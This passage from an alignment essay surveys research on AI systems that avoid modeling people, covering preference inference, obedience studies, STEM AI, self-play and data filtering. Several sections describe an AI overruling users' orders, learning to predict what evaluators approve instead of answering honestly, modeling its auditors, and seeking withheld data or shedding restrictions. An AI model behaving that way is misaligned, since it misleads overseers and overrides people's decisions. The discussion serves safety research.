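where r is the object the speaker means, w is a word that fits it, and |w| is the number of objects that w fits. That amounts to a behavior rule, that people favor words that fit fewer things. The genie would still infer which object the speaker had in mind, but so did SHRDLU whenever it decided what "it" meant. The genie could also discard the answer after carrying out the order. A model like this is very unlikely to be a person, and it contains nothing about which arguments an engineer finds convincing.

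Frank and Goodman had no formula for the expectations, so they had to ask people. A genie's builders could also ask people, then give the genie a fixed table of what staff usually mean by common phrases. If the genie instead learned separate expectations for each member of staff, it would start to build profiles of them.

Using the speaker model to compose messages is also riskier than using it to interpret them. The second equation selects words by their effect on a listener's beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are true. A genie could therefore use the model to interpret orders and have a separate program write the replies from fixed templates.

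Scontras and colleagues report that researchers have extended the model to cover the speaker's knowledge and motives other than conveying information, such as politeness. Each extension adds something about the speaker's mind that the genie's builders would have to approve. By contrast, *Pragmatics in Language Grounding* (2022) describes conversational systems for repeated exchanges whose developers left out the deeper layers of reasoning about other minds to keep the computation manageable.

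### When modeling the speaker backfires

Reasoning about why someone chose a word or an action helps only if the person chose it for the reason the listener assumes. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) studies the mistakes that follow when this assumption is wrong.

In their example, a robot watches a person walk and has to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. It already knows that the pavement is. If grass is allowed, a person who is just trying to get somewhere takes either route equally often. A person who is trying to teach the robot always takes the grass, to show that it is allowed. Now suppose the person takes the pavement, and the robot started out thinking that grass had an even chance of being allowed:

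| Robot's assumption about the person | Robot's confidence that grass is forbidden |
|---|---|
| Just walking | 67% |
| Teaching | 100% |

The robot that wrongly assumes teaching is certain of something that has a one-in-three chance of being false, while the robot that wrongly assumes ordinary walking is less confident than it should be, but its best guess is still right.

Milli and Dragan proved that a literal robot paired with a person who is teaching never does worse than a teaching-aware robot paired with a person who isn't. This holds whenever the person and the robot share a goal, the robot responds as well as possible to the kind of person it assumes, and people who try to teach do at least as well with a literal robot as people who don't.

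Milli and Dragan then used the movements of 60 people through a simple grid. Some of these people were trying to show a learner which colored tiles were safe. The literal program inferred the safe colors slightly more accurately even from the people who were trying to teach, though this difference was not statistically significant. Milli and Dragan suspected that people vary in how much they teach, but estimating how much each person taught did not help. They also found that a model that predicts people better can still lead to worse inferences about what those people want.

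These results support a genie that takes orders literally and asks when an order could mean more than one thing. But they concern demonstrations more than sentences, and ordinary speech depends heavily on listeners noticing what the speaker didn't say.

### Conditions nobody mentions

Asking about ambiguous words does not reveal conditions that are missing from the order. AI researchers have faced a version of this problem since the 1960s, when they named it the frame problem. A description of an action has to state what stays the same as well as what changes. When staff order a fan replaced, they mention one change, but they also want the lights, the tracks and the passengers left as they are.

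In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant say that avoiding human models is difficult, partly because they find it hard to see how an AI could turn a vague task into a correct specification without modeling people.

The task itself helps somewhat because it contains information about the people who set it. An order for a quieter fan is evidence that people hear the fan and dislike the noise. The platform contains more such information, since people built it and have kept it in a condition they can accept.

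### Preferences visible in a room

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) describes a program that infers people's unstated preferences from the state of their surroundings. In the main example, a woman named Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention a vase in the way. The vase is intact even though Alice has been walking around the room, so she probably cares about it.

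The longer the vase stays intact, the stronger the evidence that Alice cares about it. Suppose, for illustration, that the robot starts with a 50% probability that she cares, and that she would have a 10% chance of breaking the vase each day if she didn't care and would never break it if she did. If the vase is intact after one day, the probability that she cares rises to 53%. If it is still intact after 30 days, the probability is 96%.

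The program makes this kind of inference about everything in the room at once. For each possible set of preferences θ, it calculates how likely someone with those preferences would have been to leave the room in its present state s₀:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ),

where the sum covers every sequence of events τ that ends in s₀. It chooses the θ that makes the room most probable, allowing for how plausible θ was beforehand, and adds these preferences to the goal in the order.

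Shah and colleagues compared the program with three simpler methods in small simulated rooms. The first pursued only the stated goal. The second also penalized any change to the room, and the third penalized actions, such as breaking something, that made some future states unreachable.

| Test | Stated goal only | Penalty for any change | Penalty for lost options | Preferences read from the room |
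|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Avoid a moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Use a battery to keep the train running, without being told to | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Pick apples, with no order at all | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Avoid a vase far from Alice's usual path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

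The robot with a penalty for any change broke the toy train at once, because a broken train stays in the same place. The program that inferred Alice's preferences from the state of the room failed the last test. Alice would never have come near the vase, so the fact that it was unbroken was no evidence of what she wanted. The program did avoid the vase when the researchers left it unsure where Alice had started. Shah and colleagues also point out that the method would miss a preference for breathable air, since people did not put the oxygen there.

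The program needs a model of the human. It assumes that Alice plans her actions and usually chooses well, and it also has to assume how long she has been acting. If it assumes 100 steps when she has had far fewer, it infers from two apples in a basket that she doesn't much want apples. The researchers also gave the program a full description of how the room works and a list of features that might matter. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) relaxed these requirements by using neural networks to work backward from the present. Its program reproduced a simulated robot's skill after seeing the robot in a single state.

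A behaviorist genie could use the penalty for lost options, which requires no model of Alice. The penalty passed three of the five tests, and in the two it failed, a user could have given an explicit order. Shah and colleagues doubted whether a robot should perform a task that it has only inferred. Performing such a task would be a fault in a genie, which is supposed to do what people order and then stop.

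The penalty is much less useful when the genie is asked to build a railway. Digging a tunnel and demolishing a row of shops both rule out many future options, but a city might welcome the tunnel and fight to keep the shops. The genie would need the city to give it a list of permitted changes, or it would need some knowledge of which losses people mind.

### What language models do with incomplete orders

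Tests in 2026 suggest that modern language models often fail to supply the missing conditions, even though they know far more about people than Shah and colleagues' program did. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simple-looking requests with hidden requirements, such as protecting someone's privacy or avoiding an irreversible mistake. The models could discover these requirements by exploring a simulated environment. The best model passed 48.3% of the scenarios. This result dates from February 2026, and developers have since released stronger models.

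In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as agents that complete tasks with software tools. They wrote full instructions for 48 tasks, then made the goal, context or constraints ambiguous or removed them. For a task about counting the lines in a file, for example, they reduced one version of the instructions to a request for a suitable summary. They ran five models with four kinds of supporting software, for 20,160 runs in all.

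Unclear goals lowered the share of tasks that agents completed by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear constraints lowered it by only 2.1 points, but they lowered the share of runs that obeyed the constraints by 73.0 points. Breaking a constraint is the more dangerous failure for a user because the work looks finished.

The score is harsh in one respect, because the agents had to obey rules that some versions of the instructions omitted. An experienced employee might guess that stored passwords are off limits but might not guess every other rule. Even so, the size of the drop suggests the agents had been obeying the rules mainly because the instructions stated them. If so, much of the safety in the fully specified runs came from written rules, which a behaviorist genie could also follow.

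Answers to the agents' questions would have solved only part of the problem. Nobody answered them in these runs, so Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit by replacing the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with the same system's average result under full instructions. This recovered much of the unfinished work but left most of the broken constraints. An agent that doesn't notice a missing rule has no reason to ask about it. A genie's builders could instead require it to ask before certain actions, such as opening a restricted file or closing a platform, even when the order seems clear.

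A genie that asks questions must also interpret the answers. *LHAW* (2026), a method for testing agents on long tasks with missing information, separately scores misreading the literal words of a user's answer, applying it to the wrong part of the task, and missing what it implies. If the genie asks when to replace the fan and the staff reply "not during the rush", it still has to know when the rush is.

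### When an order is a mistake

Even a clear order with a full list of conditions might not serve the purpose of the person who gave it. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) ask when a robot should act on what a person seems to want instead of what the person orders. They give the example of a self-driving car that should let its owner take over in snow but not let a child switch to manual driving by accident.

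They studied a simplified assistance game. In each round, a person orders one of several actions, and the robot can obey or do something else. The person knows how much each feature of an action matters but sometimes orders the wrong action. The robot estimates these weights from past orders. Its advantage over an obedient robot is

Δ = E[R(action taken) − R(action ordered)],

where R is the value to the person. Whenever the robot obeys, the difference is zero, so it can do better than obedience only by sometimes disobeying.

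Milli and colleagues proved that a robot with a correct model of the person does at least as well on average as an obedient one, and does better if the person makes mistakes. As it learns the person's preferences, it eventually follows an order only when that order is the best one. More mistakes increase the robot's eventual advantage but also slow its learning.

The result reverses if the AI's model omits something the person cares about. Suppose a planner can choose among three station designs that save passengers one, three or five minutes. She orders the three-minute design because it is the only one with elevators. An AI that models only time saved cannot explain her choice, because a planner who wanted to save the most time would choose five minutes and one who wanted to save the least would choose one. Her order looks like a mistake under every preference the AI can represent, so the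 AI overrules her and builds a station without elevators, which some passengers can't use.

In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models were missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but they still did better than robots that always obeyed. The researchers therefore recommend a model that is too complex over one that is too simple.

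This is a warning for a behaviorist genie, whose approved model class deliberately leaves out much of what people care about. A genie that used such a model to second-guess orders would be like the AI that knew only about minutes. A behaviorist genie should therefore obey or ask, and give up the benefit of correcting its users' mistakes. The experiment also supports Kumar and Garrabrant's advice to model people either very well or not at all, since a partial model did the most harm when the robot acted on it.

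A robot can sometimes detect that its model of a person's preferences is incomplete. Milli and colleagues had a robot obey its first ten orders while checking, for each order separately, whether any preference it could represent would justify that order. If too many orders seemed unjustifiable, it kept obeying. This robot did better than one without the check when its model was missing features, and just as well when no features were missing. A genie could use the same check to decide when to tell its builders that their specification lacks something.

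The genie could also point out mistakes without modeling the user's purpose. When the staff order the new fan, they could record the noise level they expect afterward. If the genie predicts that a loose grille will keep the platform just as loud, it can report the difference and wait.

### From theorems to transit

Tasks differ in how much of this missing information an order can supply. Kumar and Garrabrant give theorem proving and atomically precise manufacturing, which means building objects with control over individual atoms, as examples of tasks that people can specify without reference to human preferences. They contrast these with transit design. The tasks below run from the least to the most knowledge of people needed:

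| Task | What a written order can settle | Knowledge of people still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a given theorem | The statement and the rules of proof | Almost none |
| Build an object atom by atom | The position of each atom | Which by-products would harm people |
| Develop a heat-resistant alloy | Temperature, strength and price | Which ingredients are unsafe to mine or handle |
| Replace a platform fan | Noise, airflow and working hours | Which disruptions passengers can tolerate |
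| Cure a patient's cancer | Which tumor to remove | What counts as health, and which risks the patient accepts |
| Design a city's transit system | Budget, gradients and capacity | Where people want to go, what they dislike, and who should benefit |

Much of the knowledge in the last column is not psychological. For example, a metal's toxicity is a fact about bodies, and engineers can write it down as a limit. Detailed knowledge of what people want is hard to avoid only in the last two rows, and even there people could supply some of it by making decisions themselves. The city could decide which districts should benefit before the genie draws any lines.

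The tasks at the top have a different weakness. A proof checker can confirm a proof without modeling humans, but its output doesn't show which theorems are worth proving or what people should do with the results. Kumar and Garrabrant ask how anyone would turn success at such tasks into a better future, and they think it isn't obvious that giving people access to a very capable system would achieve this.

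### A richer model of the programmers

Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* ranks AI systems by how much they understand about their users:

1. The AI has no understanding of intentions. If told to cure cancer, it may propose plans that kill the patient, and the user has to veto them.
2. It knows in general what matters to people, such as health, so fewer of its plans need a veto.
3. It models what users believe, and reports when it expects a result that they don't.
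4. It has a psychological model that predicts users' behavior and reveals their preferences.
5. It notices when further knowledge might change a user's mind.
6. It does what users would have ordered if they were as intelligent as the AI.

A behaviorist genie fits the first two levels, since a list of important things is not a model of anyone's mind. Arbital warns that higher levels bring the AI closer to being able to deceive its programmers, and might also involve mind crime. Higher levels could also make users careless. If an AI interprets 99% of orders correctly, its users may stop checking, though it will still get about ten in every thousand wrong. The risk may be smaller if the AI uses its understanding of people only to flag plans that a simpler method produced.

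Yudkowsky's possible exception for the programmers would let a genie model them at a somewhat higher level than other people, but Arbital does not specify what the richer model would contain. It could record which object an order refers to, what result would complete the job, and what the programmers have said must not change. If the programmers wrote down their expectations, the genie could get most of the benefit of the third level without having to infer what they believe.

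Modeling what programmers want from a station design is dangerous if they also audit the genie's work, because that model is close to a model of what they will approve. The builders could reduce this risk by having different people give orders and audit the work, and by erasing the genie's record of intentions after each job. They would still have to stop the genie from learning about the auditors from rejected designs. If an auditor sends back three designs for lacking elevators, a genie that sees the reasons learns something useful about stations but also something about the auditor.

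## Science and mathematics learned without human data

An AI needs to know very little about people to prove theorems or develop alloys. It may still learn a great deal about them if its developers teach it to reason by training it on human writing. A behaviorist genie for science would be easier to build if an AI could learn to reason well without human writing.

### STEM AI

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, examines STEM AI, the proposal that Garrabrant and Shah later debated. Besides limiting the training to abstract technical problems, developers would inspect the model's internal activity to check that it never thinks about anything else. Hubinger, then a research fellow at MIRI, assesses each of his 11 proposals on four points:

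- Outer alignment: would people like an AI that really pursued its training objective?
- Inner alignment: will training produce an AI that pursues that objective and not some other?
- Training competitiveness: could a team that is ahead of its rivals afford this kind of training without losing its lead?
- Performance competitiveness: would the finished AI do the jobs people want advanced AI to do?

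Hubinger thinks STEM AI probably fails on outer alignment, because the best possible solver of scientific problems would have goals that put it in conflict with people, such as getting more resources. STEM AI could still be safe if training never produces such a solver, and Hubinger thinks that not modeling humans could make this much easier to ensure.

On inner alignment, Hubinger points out that a model that thinks only about its assigned problems could still create another model that thinks about other things. An AI that designs alloys might write a search program that starts learning about the laboratory's staff. Developers could try to keep all optimizers out of the model, or allow only short-sighted ones that ignore the consequences of their outputs. Hubinger expects either to be easier if the AI doesn't model people, because modeling an agent makes a system more likely to become one.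 But he doubts that anyone can cleanly separate modeling from optimizing, since predicting a strong Go player, for example, means searching for strong moves.

Hubinger considers performance competitiveness one of the proposal's biggest problems, since an AI confined to science can't do most other work. It couldn't even help researchers align other AI systems with people, because its safety depends on not thinking about people. But advances in protein folding or nanotechnology could be worth more than anything else advanced AI produces. In 2020, Hubinger left open whether the AI would be competitive to train, which he thought would depend on how hard scientific problems are for machine learning compared with language or robotics.

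### Go and proteins

In 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned to play Go with almost no human material. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how it started with the rules and played random moves against itself. A search program used its neural network to look ahead and choose moves, and the results of the games trained the network. The improved network then made the search stronger, and the cycle repeated. AlphaGo Zero's only input was the stones on the board, whereas earlier versions also used features engineers designed by hand, according to DeepMind (2017). Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) reported that after three days it beat the original AlphaGo by 100 games to 0.

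Go suits this method because the rules determine the result of every game without a human judge. Even two players who move at random produce a winner, so the network can learn from the start.

AlphaFold learned the shapes of proteins from laboratory measurements, because they can't be learned from a set of rules. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, trained it on structures from a public database. Biologists had determined the structures of about 100,000 different proteins, often after months or years of work on each. AlphaFold takes a protein's sequence of chemical units, compares it with the sequences of related proteins, and predicts the position of every non-hydrogen atom. The researchers also used a trained version to predict structures for about 350,000 more sequences, kept the predictions with the highest confidence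 scores, and trained a new network on these and the database structures.

In a 2020 blind test on recently solved protein structures, AlphaFold's typical error in backbone position was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. AlphaFold depended on decades of human work, but its data described molecules rather than what people think. At most, the data reflected people's choices about which proteins to study.

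### Two ways to learn proofs

Mathematics is harder to learn from scratch than Go because a program that learns from its successes needs some early ones, and random attempts at a proof almost never succeed. Suppose a proof takes ten steps, and at each step one option in 100 works. A program that chose at random would find the proof about once in 10²⁰ attempts. A program that had learned from human proofs to choose correctly half the time would find it about once in 1,000 attempts.

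AlphaGeometry avoided this problem by not aiming at any particular theorem. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) generated nearly a billion random sets of starting conditions, such as a few points and the lines through them. A program then used fixed rules of geometry to deduce what followed from each set. Each conclusion was a theorem, and tracing it back to the conditions it needed gave a proof. The researchers trained a language model from scratch on the resulting set of about 100 million different theorems and their proofs.

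The language model's job was to suggest additions to a diagram. To prove that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles, for example, it helps to mark the midpoint of the third side. The deduction program tried to prove a theorem by itself, and when it got stuck, the language model added a point and the program tried again. Trinh and colleagues tested several sources of suggestions on 30 geometry problems adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students:

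| Source of suggested additions | Problems solved (out of 30) |
|---|---|
| None | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 15 |
| Rules of thumb written by experts | 18 |
| Language model trained on generated proofs | 25 |

AlphaGeometry's language model, which had never seen a human proof, helped the deduction program far more than GPT-4, which had learned from human text. But GPT-4 is a 2023 model not trained specially for this task, and people still supplied AlphaGeometry's rules of deduction and its list of possible constructions. The method also depends on having a program that can deduce many consequences quickly. Plane geometry has one, but about a quarter of the relevant Olympiad problems could not be written in the program's language.

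AlphaProof covered more of mathematics and used much more human material. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, trained it to write proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. The training had three stages:

1. The network learned to predict code and mathematical text, using about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).
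2. It learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean.
3. It tried to prove or disprove millions of problems, and learned from the attempts that Lean accepted.

The third stage resembles AlphaGo Zero's training, except that AlphaProof needed a supply of problems, because mathematics has no single starting position like Go's empty board. A language model based on Google's Gemini translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, often in many versions, producing about 80 million formal problems. Even a mistranslated problem was useful, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove it.

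At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, and a successor to AlphaGeometry solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal, though AlphaProof took two to three days on each problem it solved. Human text contributed here too, through Gemini 1.5 Pro, which suggested hundreds of candidate answers for AlphaProof to test on problems that asked contestants to find an answer before proving it.

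Hubert and colleagues call the first stage of training "an essential foundation" for learning from the much smaller collection of formal proofs. A network trained this way probably knows less about people than a chatbot does, but the explanations and comments that mathematicians and programmers write for readers contain information about what those readers find confusing.

### Self-play on a text-trained model

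AlphaProof still needed people to supply most of its problems. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a model invent its own. Each problem involves a short computer program, an input and the resulting output. The model sees part of this and has to work out the rest:

- Given the program and the input, it predicts the output.
- Given the program and the output, it finds an input that would produce it.
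- Given several inputs and outputs, along with a short description, it writes the program.

Running the code shows whether the answer is right, so no person has to check it. The same model writes the problems and solves them. If r is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed, the model's reward for writing that problem is

1 − r if 0 < r < 1, and 0 otherwise.

A problem that the model solves in one of eight attempts therefore earns 0.875, one that it solves in seven of eight earns 0.125, and one that it always or never solves earns nothing. This pushes the model to write problems it can barely solve, so the problems get harder as it improves.

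The researchers gave the model only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. After training, their main model averaged 50.4 on standard tests of coding and mathematics, 1.8 points more than the best comparable model that practiced on problems people had selected. Its mathematics score rose by 15.2 points, although it had practiced only on code.

Zhao and colleagues describe this as training "with zero data", but that is true only of the self-play. They started from language models that developers had already trained on human text and code, and the results depended heavily on which one they used:

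| Starting model | Average score before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder (3 billion) | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder (7 billion) | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder (14 billion) | 40.1 | 53.3 |

The stronger Qwen models gained far more than Llama, which suggests that self-play develops abilities a model already has more easily than it creates new ones. A network with random parameters (its adjustable numbers) would almost never write a program that runs, so it would have almost nothing to learn from. A program that looks for proofs at random has the same problem.

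A system that practices only on code can still be unsuitable as a behaviorist genie if it starts from a text-trained model, because it begins self-play with whatever that model knows about people. Zhao and colleagues noticed that the Llama version occasionally produced "concerning chains of thought" during training and called for work on safer methods.

### Training on artificial patterns

Another line of research, procedural pretraining, replaces some of the human text at the start of training with data generated by a simple program. The program might produce strings of brackets, such as "([])", in which each opening bracket has a matching closing one. To predict the next bracket, a network has to keep track of which brackets are still open. A similar skill helps with sentences that have one clause inside another, but the brackets contain no information about people.

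This training can help with very different material. *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) reviews experiments in which training on artificial languages, simple algorithms and cellular automata such as the Game of Life improved networks' later performance on human language. Training on artificial languages has also improved networks that process images. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which, token for token, data from formal languages helped train a billion-parameter model more than natural language did. The paper suggests that networks could use procedural data to acquire "reasoning mechanisms independently from specific pieces of knowledge".

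That would suit STEM AI well, because developers could teach a network to reason using artificial patterns and then train it on physics and chemistry. But in most of these experiments, the network still learns from human text after training on procedural data. Many of the networks are also tiny. The controlled experiments in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) use networks with about 12.7 million parameters, while AlphaProof's network has 3 billion. A benefit at that size may shrink or disappear in a larger network trained on far more text.

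### A cheap route or a neglected one

The leading mathematical systems of 2026 are general models trained on human text. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems.

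Shah would have expected this. In his 2021 conversation with Garrabrant, he said that learning general reasoning from people seemed much easier than finding it through a process like evolution. He thought each additional piece of good decision-making that people supply would speed up the search. The proof example shows why, since no realistic increase in computing power would make up for the head start from human proofs.

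Garrabrant was less sure that an AI has so much to learn from how people actually reason. He thought people's ideas about how an ideal reasoner should make decisions might be about as useful to designers. Shah disagreed, but said he wouldn't bet on it confidently. Garrabrant could also point out that GPT-6 Astra's score doesn't come from a fair comparison, because developers have put most of their money and effort into models trained on text. The success of those models shows that the approach works, but not how well another would do with the same resources. In Go and plane geometry, where researchers seriously tried to build systems without human examples, those systems beat the ones that relied on people.

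Those two fields have a fast and exact way to generate experience, which most of science lacks. Garrabrant thought methods like self-play might also work for physics, and Shah added that this would have to happen in a simulated environment. A simulator for alloys would need to predict how real metals behave. If it were wrong about some alloys, a strong optimizer would tend to find the ones that are excellent only in the simulator. Real tests don't have this problem, but they are slow. If each heat test took a day and the AI needed a million of them, 100 furnaces running constantly would take about 27 years.

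Human text saves much of that time because it records what people have already found out. Measurements can save time too, as AlphaFold's did, and they contain much less information about people. A genie that only designs alloys could therefore learn from a large database of tested alloys, if one exists. Replacing text would be harder for an AI that must choose its own experiments or work across many sciences, because no single database or simulator covers everything it would need. Its developers might have to use text and try to filter out the parts about people.

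The evidence so far supports Shah's claim about cost, but it is much weaker on whether general reasoning requires human text at all. A better test would be to train a network as large as a leading language model only on procedural data, proofs and scientific measurements, and then give it problems from a science it had not practiced. The procedural experiments are too small to predict the result, and *Absolute Zero* can't settle the question because its models had already been trained on human text.

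## Keeping models of people out of a trained system

Developers who train a genie on scientific text would have to remove whatever the text reveals about people, then check that the genie had not worked it out anyway. Most experiments on removing knowledge from AI systems concern other subjects, such as biology. In a few, researchers have tried to damage a language model's theory of mind directly.

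### Why the gap tends to fill

Yudkowsky (2015) wrote in *Epistemic exclusion* that nobody had investigated how to make an AI permanently leave some part of reality unmodeled, or model it less accurately than it could. One problem is that most facts are linked to many others, so a system that predicts the permitted facts well will learn something about the forbidden ones.

Suppose a genie has to forecast how much electricity a city's trains will use. On half of all days passengers expect a strike, many stay at home, and the trains use 60 units on average instead of 100. Other causes add random variation with a standard deviation of 5 units. If Y is the electricity used and X is whether passengers expect a strike, the total variance is

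Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | X)] + Var(E[Y | X]) = 25 + 400 = 425.

A genie with no information about X has a typical error of √425, or about 20.6 units, while one that tracks X has a typical error of 5. Training therefore favors any internal variable that rises and falls with passengers' expectations, regardless of what the developers meant the network to represent.

Deleting every mention of strikes would not remove this pressure. On the same days, ticket sales fall and bicycle counters on the bridges record more riders, and a network can combine such data to estimate what passengers expect. If developers removed the ticket sales, the bicycle counts would remain, and if they removed all data that people affect, the genie would have little left to forecast with.

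An AI that collects its own data would also benefit from seeking out what its developers withheld, and one that can modify itself would benefit from dropping the restriction. A more stable approach is to change the task so that modeling people doesn't help the AI. The developers could weigh each train, give the genie the weight, and score only its estimate of the electricity needed to move that weight. If the remaining variation in electricity use is unrelated to strikes, knowing what passengers expect no longer improves the score. But someone else then has to forecast passenger numbers, and many tasks have no single measurement that captures everything people contribute.

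Keeping an AI away from human material also makes tests less informative. The forum post *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* considers stopping a test AI from reading human science fiction, but objects that an AI restricted this way would be a poor test case for safety methods that have to work more widely.

### Hiding people from an AI that answers questions

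In 2021, Christiano considered hiding information about people as a way to make an AI honest. Developers might train an AI to answer questions by rewarding the answers that people consider correct. They want it to learn to report what it knows, but it could instead learn to predict what people would say. If an engineer wrongly believes that a cracked beam is sound, predicting the engineer's answer earns more reward than reporting the crack. An AI that knows little about people would have trouble predicting them, so honest answering might be easier to learn.

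A simplified example shows how this could work. Suppose that training finds whichever policy needs less additional information, and that honest answering needs 200 bits. Predicting the engineer needs a 1,000-bit model of her, plus 20 bits to connect that model to the questions. If the AI has already learned a share f of the model from other data, predicting her needs only

1,000(1 − f) + 20

additional bits.

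| Share of the model already learned | Additional bits needed to predict the engineer | Easier policy to learn |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,020 | Honest answering |
| 50% | 520 | Honest answering |
| 82% | 200 | Neither |
| 100% | 20 | Predicting the engineer |

Christiano thought some leakage was inevitable, because the things people make reveal how they reason and which concepts come naturally to them. A genie that studies station plans would learn something about the people who drew them. He thought moderate leakage might be acceptable, but it made him uncomfortable. Honest answering might not use the leaked knowledge, so training could settle on a mixture of the two policies that does.

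Hiding information also fails if the AI learns to work out what people would conclude from the evidence they have. The training answers already contain enough information to infer how people picture the world, so hiding other facts would not prevent this.

More generally, Christiano distrusted "security through obscurity", in which safety depends on keeping a fixed set of facts from a system that is getting better at discovering them. He was more hopeful about making the training process too complex to predict by including other AI systems in it. Developers could increase that complexity as the AI improved. He compared this to keeping a key secret instead of hiding how a code works.

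He concluded that hiding information was probably not a good solution, and he preferred methods that would work even if the AI had a good model of people. But he conceded that hiding information would defeat the particular arguments he had recently made for why honesty is hard to train, and he might return to it if other approaches failed.

### Filtering the training data

In the most thorough test of filtering, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They tested the models with questions on related but fairly harmless topics.

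The filter first searched for documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. A small neural network then checked whether those documents were really about the forbidden subject. The researchers also tested a stricter version that removed every document the word search found, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training.

The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others. Their general abilities did not measurably decline. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material, using up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text undid the suppression but did not give the filtered models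 the missing knowledge.

Knowledge of people would be much harder to filter. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that their method works for precise facts in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. Facts about how people think appear in novels, news, manuals and code comments. Suppose 40% of a 500-billion-token training set reveals something about people, and a filter catches 99% of it. Two billion tokens would still get through, more than six times the number the researchers used in trying to reteach the biology.

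A filtered model can also use forbidden information that it receives later. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on questions about biological threats when given a passage containing the answer. Similarly, a genie that knew nothing about an engineer could learn about her from her emails. This comparison may overstate the danger, since the filtered models could read and knew ordinary biology. A genie with no social knowledge might learn less from the emails.

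The researchers also had another AI rewrite the biology documents with errors and mixed the results into the training data. This did not convincingly improve on filtering, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the documents familiarized the models with biological concepts, which helped them guess. Developers who trained a genie on false psychology to keep it from modeling people could have the same problem.

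### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Developers could instead let a network learn about people but confine what it learns to one region, then delete that region after training. In 2024, Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed a method for this called gradient routing. Each training example normally produces a small adjustment, called a gradient, to every parameter in the network. Gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments so that examples labeled with a chosen subject mainly change the region to be deleted.

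The researchers tried this on a small language model trained on children's stories, with forests as the subject to remove. Deleting the region made the model much worse at predicting stories about forests than at predicting other stories. Labeling only some of the relevant examples could be enough, apparently because the model also tended to store related, unlabeled material in the chosen region.

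In 2025, Igor Shilov and colleagues used an improved version to remove knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. When some of the labels were wrong, this method balanced removing biology and keeping other knowledge better than filtering did. The model also needed seven times as many training steps to relearn biology as a model treated with a common method for removing knowledge after training.

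Tolerance for missing labels would help, since nobody could label every sentence that reveals something about people. Developers could also keep a complete copy of the network for translating orders and use the reduced copy for planning. But forests and biology are fairly distinct subjects, whereas keeping track of who knows what may rely on the same parts of a network as keeping track of which train is on which platform. If so, deleting one ability would damage the other.

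### Inferring what the data leave out

Language models can sometimes reconstruct a fact that none of their training documents states. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Johannes Treutlein and colleagues further trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code. The models could then name the hidden city as Paris and answer other questions about it. Models trained on the results of individual coin flips could determine whether the coin was biased. In both cases, the models answered without seeing the training data again or writing out any reasoning.

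The ability was unreliable, particularly in smaller models and for more complicated facts. The models had also already learned a lot of geography, so they only had to find the city that fit the distances. A genie built from a text-trained model would have a similar list of candidates when inferring facts about people, but a genie that had never learned anything about people would not. The far stronger models of 2026 may well be better at this kind of inference.

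Traits can also pass between models through data that seem unrelated to those traits. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning. They gave one model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that didn't fit the required format, then trained a second model on the rest. Before this training, the second model named owls as its favorite animal about 12% of the time. Afterward, it did so more than 60% of the time. The effect generally appeared only when both models had started from the same network or from very closely matched ones.

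This matters if developers have a text-trained model write physics problems for a genie. If both started from the same network, checking the problems for references to people might not stop the genie from picking up the model's traits. Starting the genie from a different network would be a simple precaution. The experiment concerned preferences and harmful tendencies, so it does not show that detailed knowledge of psychology could pass through physics problems.

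### Damaging a model's theory of mind

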